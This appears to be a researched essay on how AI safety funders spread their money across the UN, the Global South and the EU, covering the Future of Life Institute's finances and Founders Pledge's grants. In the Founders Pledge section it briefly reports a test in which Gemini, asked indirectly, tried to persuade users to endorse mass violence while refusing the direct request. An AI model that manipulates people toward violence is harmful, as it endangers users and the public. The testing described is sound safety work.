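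Guterres's report suggested that large technology companies could voluntarily give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of these transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The report compared the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Unlike a tax, however, the donations could stop whenever the technology companies chose.

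Progress on the global AI fund has been slow. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, an official progress tracker, marks the financing report as completed, though that doesn't mean anyone has contributed. At the India summit in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News (2026)). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

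The expertise network has moved faster than the fund. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July, and the network began work in Geneva on the eve of the first UN Dialogue, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. The network can start with existing staff and institutions, whereas the fund needs new money to start.

Other large promises need the same scrutiny. The UN warned in 2025 that several AI funding announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money. An African summit had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, but even if it reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere could still miss out. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB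 and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began in Britain, and the first held in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the summit ended with a declaration and about $200 billion in promised investment. Guterres's target for the capacity fund is 1.5% of that sum.

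Most of the investment promises were for building or using AI. The venture capital firms General Catalyst and Lightspeed together committed $15 billion. The Indian government also launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary collection of more than 80 examples of AI in use in over 30 countries.

Google said it intended to train 20 million Indian civil servants. Such training could help governance if officials learned to question a supplier's claims, but a company that sells AI has little reason to teach them to reject its products. A ministry would do better to get that part of the training from an organization that doesn't sell AI.

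Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) judged the summit declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The think tank criticised the declaration for not settling how countries would fill gaps in infrastructure, computing power and funding, and regretted that the middle powers had not formed a new coalition. Earlier summits had produced commitments to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models.

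According to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), the summit gave countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America a more prominent role, but they influenced its tone more than its substance. DFRLab thought the summit's lasting effect would depend on how well India connected it to the UN's work. The main immediate result for governance funding was that Guterres asked a room full of possible donors for money.

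### Groups that work on catastrophic risk

A few small organisations in the Global South work on the dangers that concern safety funders. One is ILINA, a Kenyan programme that trains African researchers. Its governance fellows can use test results and local evidence about AI's effects to study how African governments should regulate AI in line with safety aims (ILINA). A ministry would need this kind of expertise to read a technical evaluation.

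Open Philanthropy gave $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, ILINA's founder, for a research fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship focused on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a major priority. The tally of AI governance grants excludes this money because Open Philanthropy classed it as building a community of people concerned with catastrophic risks. Adding it to the $376,000 for Latin America under the loosest count brings the total for the two regions to $670,000, slightly more than Langsikt received for work in Norway alone.

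ILINA has also sought funding on Manifund, a website where people propose projects for others to fund. According to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme wanted about $80,000 for travel and stipends of $12,000 each. That would cover stipends for six junior fellows and leave about $8,000 for travel. ILINA reports that earlier participants have joined leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, which is a good sign for the training. Participants who leave for jobs in London or Washington may do valuable work, but they don't add to the capacity of an African government.

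The Observatorio, the Spanish-speaking group in the tally, is better funded, with two grants totaling about $322,000. The most visible product of that money is the AI Risk Explorer website, but an official who has only days to comment on a draft law probably needs to talk to someone.

Other groups are at a much earlier stage. The volunteer-run AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, 22 of whom finished the course, according to Kyalo, in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. The group asked Manifund's donors for $5,000 and had received nothing a month before its deadline in February 2026. Investigating a grant of that size could easily cost Coefficient Giving more than $5,000 in staff time.

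The Centre for African AI Risk and Governance isn't yet registered. It was still deciding whether to register in an African country or operate through a sponsor in the United States or Britain. A sponsor could make it easier to accept American money. The centre planned to meet ministry officials and apply for grants of $100,000 to $250,000 by December 2026, according to Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*. Much of that range is below the minimum that Coefficient Giving preferred for first grants.

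All these groups could use small grants from a donor who already knows the region. The main risk is that a volunteer group will close after a year, but with grants of $5,000 or even $80,000, a funder can afford several failures.

### Whether capacity there would reduce catastrophic risk

Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe has a strong argument for spending the money elsewhere. Countries outside the United States and China together have only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Kenya can't order a company in San Francisco to change how it trains a model. The EU can threaten to exclude a company from a rich market, but a company might leave Kenya if compliance cost more than its sales there. On this view, a Kenyan regulator may be very useful to Kenyans but do almost nothing to make the most advanced models safer.

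Supporters of funding the Global South reply that people there will bear many of the harms. An attacker using an AI model could shut down a hospital in Accra as easily as one in Boston, and a poorer hospital may take longer to recover. This is a good reason to pay for local defences. It doesn't show that a grant in Accra would prevent the attack, so it should persuade development donors more than a funder trying to change how companies build models.

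Votes at the UN are more relevant to safety. Developing countries have most of them, so they could influence the common understandings due in 2027. A delegate who knows why loss of control worries scientists could defend a sentence about it when others want to delete it. Training a few dozen delegates would be cheap, but its value, like that of other work at the UN, depends on whether the United States and China eventually want an agreement.

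AI companies also need labour and data from these countries. Workers in Kenya and elsewhere label data, and users supply text and recordings in languages that models handle badly. A government could demand better working conditions or safety information in return. A government that did this alone would risk losing the work to a neighbour with looser rules, so several countries would probably have to act together.

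The chance to influence new rules may be more valuable. Officials drafting a country's first AI law have no existing system to protect, and a researcher can suggest that they include a duty to report serious incidents. AI4D's record suggests that access to such officials is affordable. It spent £7.5 million of British and Canadian money in the first financial year. Even if all of it had gone towards the 11 policies, each would have cost about £680,000. But most of those policies probably barely cover advanced models, and a safety funder would need to pay for people who could propose rules that do.

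The case would become stronger if more countries hosted powerful computers. India's 58,000 chips, including those promised, are spread across many users, but a government that can see who rents large numbers of chips could help enforce an international limit on dangerous training. For a safety funder, India and other likely hosts are therefore better places to start than the countries with the least AI capacity, which the UN's fund would prioritize.

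### Who sets the agenda

Foreign donors who pay for a country's AI researchers also influence what those researchers study. AI4D's highest governing body, which approves its budgets and plans, has two members, one from the FCDO and one from IDRC. No African or Asian institution has a seat. Grantees have been consulted on at least six national AI strategies, so the two agencies' choices may affect laws in countries where the agencies aren't accountable to voters.

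Donors' domestic politics can also limit who and what they fund. Canada has restricted research funding for people with ties to certain foreign research organisations, and IDRC has had to study how many researchers in the Indo-Pacific the rule might exclude. Britain's new aid priorities, announced in July 2026, are humanitarian relief, health, and climate and nature, and don't include digital technology.

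AI4D's funders reply that local leadership is one of their principles. The labs belong to public universities in Africa, and IDRC presents the programme as a way for local experts to solve their own countries' problems and gain more influence in global debates. The funders have also changed some plans in response to feedback. After a grantee said the mentoring scheme needed adjusting, for example, the programme restructured it to give mentors and developers more direct contact.

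These are real concessions, but being free to shape a project doesn't let a grantee choose which projects get money. A Kenyan researcher can design a better study of AI in maternal health and still find no funder for a study of how police use facial recognition. Safety funders face the same objection, because an African fellowship built around longtermism starts with a foreign donor's priorities, even if an African runs it and the fellows come to share those priorities.

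Local control also has practical limits when few institutions can manage large grants. The FCDO lists overwhelming a small number of African institutions as a risk, and IDRC has considered sending money through bigger intermediaries while it helps local ones improve their financial management. Intermediaries can distribute the money sooner, but they may keep the best-paid jobs and the relationships with donors.

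Longer grants would help more. Institutions can take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years, according to an Emirates Foundation white paper reported by Khaleej Times. A group that has to reapply every two years will pay close attention to what its donor wants next. With ten years of general support, it could disagree more safely. AI4D could also give African and Asian institutions seats on its executive committee at almost no cost.

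## The Future of Life Institute and the other safety funders

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, has had large reserves since 2021, when a single donor gave it cryptocurrency with a market value of more than $600 million. That made it the safety funder best able to pay for work that Coefficient Giving did not fund. It did some of this work itself in Brussels, but its identifiable grants for the neglected arenas are far smaller than Coefficient Giving's.

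### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, including Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants, according to the institute's *Finances*. But the institute stayed small for years, with revenue of about $482,000 in 2020, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's summary of its tax returns.

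In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, which also draws on the tax returns, records $665.9 million in non-cash gifts that year, nearly 1,400 times the previous year's revenue. Buterin had expected the institute to get $10–25 million for the tokens, but it sold them for roughly $500 million.

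These figures differ because the market price is what the next token sells for, and selling many tokens pushes that price down. Suppose someone owns 100 tokens priced at $10 each, worth $1,000 on paper. If each sale lowers the price by 10 cents, the owner gets $10 for the first token, 10 cents for the last and $505 in total. If each sale lowers the price by $1, the owner gets only $55 before the price reaches zero. Buterin presumably expected something like the second case, but selling the tokens lowered the price much less than that.

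The institute's accounts show roughly what happened next:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-cash gifts on arrival, 2021 | $665.9 million |
| Loss on assets sold in 2021 | −$123.6 million |
| Left after the 2021 sales | $542.3 million |
| Loss on investments in 2022 | −$150.8 million |
| Left after both years' losses | $391.5 million |

The estimate of $500 million falls between the two balances. At the end of 2021 the institute still held $123.9 million in "other assets", which probably included unsold tokens. A year later its digital assets were worth only $28,400, so it had sold or given away nearly all of them. If the tokens lost about $42 million in value during 2022 and ordinary investments lost the rest, the total from the tokens would be $500 million. The accounts don't separate the two kinds of loss, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

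The $391.5 million figure is a better measure of what the gift could fund because it excludes money lost on investments. It is still more than 60 times the $6.1 million in published grants that Coefficient Giving made for the neglected arenas.

### How the gift became an endowment

The institute soon passed most of the money on. It made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, and about half of that went to two organisations run by its own leaders.

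The larger of these is the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of grants compiled from the tax returns, records $162.6 million to set it up. Kindora dates this to 2025, but Lightcone's own return, reproduced by Siviq, shows that it received the money in 2022. Lightcone's four directors that year, Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, were also directors or officers of the institute.

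The other is the Future of Life Foundation, which received $25 million. It had made no grants by the end of 2022 and still held the whole sum, according to Siviq. Lightcone's formal purpose is to support this foundation's mission, though Lightcone has since given more money to the institute.

Lightcone made only one grant in 2022, which was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can still recommend who receives it. The charity reports the grants from all its accounts together, so outsiders usually can't tell which donor recommended a particular grant.

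The institute had sent $10 million to the same community foundation in 2021, and Lightcone later sent another $10.75 million, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. If all of this went into donor-advised funds, the institute's leaders could direct almost $31 million, and neither organisation's tax returns would name the final recipients. A group in Geneva or Nairobi might have received some of it.

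Kindora names the recipients of about $192 million in grants from 2022, but not of the remaining $181 million or so. All the recipients it lists have American addresses. American charities report their foreign grants separately, so the remaining money may have gone abroad, or the list may be incomplete.

The institute has relied mainly on transfers from Lightcone since then. In 2025 Lightcone gave it $45.2 million and all other donors combined gave about $37,000, according to the institute's *Financial Statements*. The table below takes its 2023 and 2024 figures from the institute's *Audited Financial Statements* and its 2022 figures from an earlier set of accounts the institute published. "Own work" covers all spending except grants and includes management.

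| Year | Grants | Own work | Marketing, within own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $6.3 million | No separate figure |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $7.1 million | $1.0 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $10.1 million | $1.9 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | $19.5 million | $5.8 million |

The Future of Life Institute says Buterin's gift serves partly as an endowment. An endowment usually pays out about 5% a year so that it can last indefinitely. Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, 5% of which is $8.7 million. Lightcone gave the institute five times as much in 2025. At that pace, and without investment gains, Lightcone would run out of money in under four years, although the institute's leaders may have other money to draw on. They seem to have decided that the next few years matter more than keeping the fund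 intact, which is reasonable for people who expect transformative AI soon.

### Lobbying for the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software for ranking job applicants would have had legal duties, but the company selling the general model behind that software might have had none if it hadn't named a use for the model. The Future of Life Institute pressed legislators to cover the models themselves, and the final Act does.

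Politico credited the institute with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the Act, according to NEWS.am. Google and Microsoft lost some of those arguments. Most people thought the institute had been effective in Brussels, though some worried that it drew attention from more pressing problems to unlikely ones.

It is uncertain how much of the result the institute caused. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the sudden popularity of chatbots would probably have led them to add rules on general-purpose models anyway. The institute probably contributed most by starting early, because legislators already had arguments and wording from it and others to work from when ChatGPT appeared.

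The institute's work on the Act was also cheap. The institute spent about $16 million on all of its own work worldwide from 2021 to 2023, while legislators were writing the Act. If a tenth of that went towards the Act, to pick an illustrative share, the cost would be $1.6 million. Coefficient Giving's only published grant for EU policy work was $110,000.

The institute also gave The Future Society $120,000 in 2021 for "advocacy around the EU AI Act", according to Intellispect. The tax return lists an American address for The Future Society, so a search for grants to European organisations would miss this one. The grant came when legislators had only just begun work on the proposal and a good argument could still change the structure of the law.

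The institute has kept working on Europe since the Act passed. It publishes Uuk's newsletter about the law and free guides to it. Its accounts for several years appear in the German parliament's lobby register, which suggests it lobbies in Berlin as well as Brussels. In 2024 it had a director of policy and a separate director of US policy, on nearly equal salaries, so American policy was evidently only part of its policy work. Aguirre, its executive director, also sits on the boards of Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Asia. The institute's audit lists both organisations but not their spending.

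A foundation that only makes grants needs to find a capable group in Brussels before it can pay for advocacy there. The institute could hire the people itself, and its record in Brussels shows one way to deal with the shortage of applicants that Muehlhauser described. The drawback is that the expertise stays inside an American organisation and depends on its priorities.

### Grants for global institutions and the Global South

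According to the EA Forum, the institute advocates at the United Nations as well as to the US government and the EU. The cost of any UN work by its own staff would fall under payroll and travel, which the accounts don't break down by location. The grants are easier to examine, and those clearly linked to global governance are tiny.

The institute gave $15,000 each to Metagov and Legal Priorities for research on the design of global governance institutions. The amount matches its call for proposals on global institutions to govern AI. It also gave $100,000 to Longview's American branch for "finding solutions to collective action problems", a description that could cover an AI treaty or something quite different.

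The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior figures, may have received more. In 2024 it shared a $2.47 million grant with the advocacy group Encode, the journalism organisation Tarbell, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war. An equal split between the five would give The Elders about $494,000, but the tax return doesn't show how the money was divided. Former presidents can get meetings with current ones, so a group like this might be a good way to raise AI risk with governments that no think tank can reach.

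There is even less for the Global South. Kindora mentions a programme on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but names no recipient in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The institute also offers doctoral fellowships on US-China AI governance. These may help people in both countries understand each other's rules, but they wouldn't help a Kenyan ministry write AI rules for Kenya.

Some grants to recipients with American addresses were for work in other countries. For example, the institute gave $292,264 to CAF America, a charity that passes donations on to organisations abroad. The money was for Teesside University in England, the foundation of a university in Montreal and a research institute in Austria. The record doesn't show what any of them did with it.

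Even on a generous count, the institute's named grants for the neglected arenas fall well short of $1 million:

| What the count includes | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act advocacy and the two studies of global institutions | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Longview, and a second grant to The Future Society for better AI governance | $135,000 | $285,000 |
| The Elders, if the shared grant was split equally | $494,000 | $779,000 |

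Purely American recipients received more money. The Federation of American Scientists in Washington received $750,000 in 2024 to study how AI affects global risk, according to Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*. That is five times the amount in the first row of the table. The institute and Lightcone have together given about $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which works to make news more reliable. That money isn't for AI governance, but it shows how much they can give to a single organisation they believe in.

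The institute's 2025 grants could change this comparison. They rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million that year, and the audit doesn't list the recipients. If even 5% went to groups in the neglected arenas, that would be over $1.3 million, more than all the earlier named grants combined.

### The break with Buterin

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute because he objected to its political advocacy. His objection resembles Coefficient Giving's caution in 2020 about policy campaigns. A donor who expected to fund research on several kinds of catastrophe may reasonably dislike funding campaigns about one of them.

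The accounts support part of his complaint. Spending on marketing and communications tripled from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's published grants for the neglected arenas over more than five years. Spending on legal and professional services also more than doubled. But these categories can include websites, films and accountants as well as political campaigns, so they don't show how much went to advocacy. Aguirre is also on the board of Future of Life Action and Research, whose name suggests it may do some of the campaigning, and its spending wouldn't appear in the institute's accounts.

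The Future of Life Institute's published terms supported Aguirre's reply. The institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional, so he can't take the money back, and it gives him no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its board and staff decide its policy positions. Tallinn is the only donor with a say in them, because he sits on the board.

The gift came without conditions, which made it valuable to the institute but left Buterin able to do little when he disagreed. Other wealthy donors who watched the dispute may attach more conditions to their gifts. That would probably make it harder for a policy group to get the years of unrestricted support it needs to work on a law.

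The institute's work on the AI Act was also political advocacy. If it had confined itself to research, as Coefficient Giving mostly did, covering general-purpose models would have had one fewer well-funded supporter. People who think the rules on those models are good therefore have reason to hesitate before concluding that safety funders should stay out of politics, while people who think the rules will slow American companies and help Chinese ones can draw that conclusion.

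### The size of the other safety funders

Several other donors share Coefficient Giving's concern about catastrophic risk, and most of them expect to give much more in 2026 than in 2025. The figures below are partly estimates from public announcements, and some money may appear in two rows because these organisations also fund one another. The last column shows the money for 2026 per staff member working on AI safety.

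| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Staff | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (estimate) | $1 billion (expected) | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million (estimate) | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million (estimate) | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million (estimate) | $100 million (planned) | 8 | $12.5 million |
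| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million (planned) | 8 | $2.5–5 million |
| AISTOF | $10 million (estimate) | No figure | 1 | No figure |

Longview, which ran the joint project with the OECD, mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them, though it also has funds of its own. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The estimate for the year assumes that the second half will match the first, so a few large gifts could easily make it too high or too low.

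The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $393,000. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million, so the smaller fund is a more natural source of money for a new group in Berlin or Bogotá. Tallinn also wants governments to restrict AI through measures such as liability laws, off-switches and data-centre certificates, any of which a European or Asian government could adopt.

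Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, formerly called Polaris Ventures. Its AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced ones. AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has raised about $30 million in three years, and the figure in the table is that total divided by three.

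These totals don't show how much money went to Europe, the UN or the Global South, though some probably did. For example, the other funders in the table could plausibly be funding SaferAI, CeSIA and KIRA, none of which appears among Coefficient Giving's published grants.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on young people. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI about security incidents. A Brussels group that took the foundation's money while advising officials on that case would have a conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute, by comparison, refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies that want to build AGI.

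So the fastest-growing source of safety money may be the least suitable for funding work on enforcement. It could still pay for hospitals' cyber defences in poorer countries or for research on detecting pathogens, where its stake in OpenAI matters less.

### Founders Pledge and the AI Office

The clearest example of a safety funder filling a gap in Europe is also one of the smallest. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants for AI work in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026):

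| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications in the UK |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results |

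The two grants for the AI Office come to $700,000, or 60% of the total. Adding the grant to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, brings the share linked to continental Europe to 86%. That share is an upper limit because some of Future Matters' work concerns the United States.

The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks, and the code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of them. To enforce that duty, the AI Office needs a way to measure whether a model will manipulate people. A tester might ask a model to persuade a user to support political violence, and record whether the model tries. Repeating this with many topics and phrasings would give the Office a rate it could compare between models.

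FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had already shown why the phrasing matters. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, but refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from the funder, which supports FAR.AI, but it describes a test that led a leading developer to change its model, which is unusual in this field.

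Apart's grant paid for a six-month task force to produce the measurements the Office needed before its powers took effect in August 2026. The EvalEval grant addresses a related problem. Two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same test because they set it up differently and didn't record how. The coalition has designed a standard format for recording the setup, and the American government's testing institute has adopted it. A European official could use these records to judge whether a company's own score is comparable with an independent one.

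Founders Pledge thinks the AI Office relies on outside experts even for its basic work. That makes these grants useful, but it also means private donors are paying for part of a regulator's evidence. The Commission would be wise to publish who funds its testers and eventually fund them itself.

The two grants total $700,000, more than six times Coefficient Giving's only published grant for EU policy work. The comparison slightly favors Founders Pledge, because the tally of Coefficient Giving's grants leaves out technical research and these tests are partly technical, though they were designed for a specific regulator and deadline. A fund that granted only about $1.2 million in six months found this work, so a shortage of opportunities can't fully explain why larger funders have so few published grants for EU policy work.

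### How independent the funders are

A second donor helps most when it notices good projects that the first one missed. That is less likely if both ask the same people for advice or get their money from the same fortune.

Tallinn connects several of these organisations. He supplies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, sits on the institute's board and was a director of both the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation in 2022. He and Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, were also early donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker separate from the Lightcone Foundation. Lightcone Commons plans to give about $20 million in 2026 using the same selection process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

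The institute has received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. It has in turn given $161,865 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship. These grants show that the funders know one another well and sometimes support the same projects, but they are too small to give anyone control over an organisation that spends $46 million a year.

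Longview is closer to Coefficient Giving, which paid for Longview's work with the OECD. Longview also advises many of the new donors who might otherwise have brought a fresh view. If the two staffs hear about the same groups through the same contacts, ten more donors may only bring more money to groups that both already know.

These funders disagree about policy, though. Tallinn and the institute were much more willing than Coefficient Giving to ask governments for restrictions. That difference probably explains the institute's success in Brussels better than its location or contacts do. It is also a good reason to want several large safety funders, even if they share some friends.

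Macroscopic looks more independent, with its own founders and some unusual interests. As a Swiss foundation, it could also supply the identifiably European money that Coefficient Giving recommends for European policy groups. Tallinn, who is Estonian, arguably could too. A Brussels group with grants from both could point to European backers without seeking funders outside AI safety. However, Macroscopic's published priorities don't include EU policy, so someone would first have to persuade it to fund that work.

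A group in Europe that wanted donors whose money and outlook both differed from Coefficient Giving's would mostly have to look to rights-based funders such as the European AI & Society Fund.

### Whether growth in 2026 changed the geography

Coefficient Giving gave about 75% of the money in the table of funders in 2025. If the estimates hold, its expected $1 billion would be about 58% in 2026, and the other funders' total would rise from about $135 million to $730 million, even without a figure for AISTOF.

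If 2% of the $730 million went to the neglected arenas, they would receive $14.6 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving's published grants provided them over more than five years.

Limited staff time may keep this from happening by itself. Longview has $27 million for each adviser, so its advisers can't spend weeks investigating a $100,000 request from a group they have never met. The OpenAI Foundation's two grantmakers have even less time. Both funders will probably favour large grants to organisations that already have a good reputation, most of which are in the United States and Britain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has more staff time for each dollar, but it doesn't expect to grow much.

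The clearest signs of change are the Founders Pledge grants and the Future of Life Institute's new organisations for Europe and Asia. Founders Pledge has shown that a small team can find useful work at the AI Office before a deadline. The institute has far more money and long experience in Brussels, so it could do the same on a larger scale. It would have to decide how much of its remaining endowment to spend outside the United States while its American campaigns grow.
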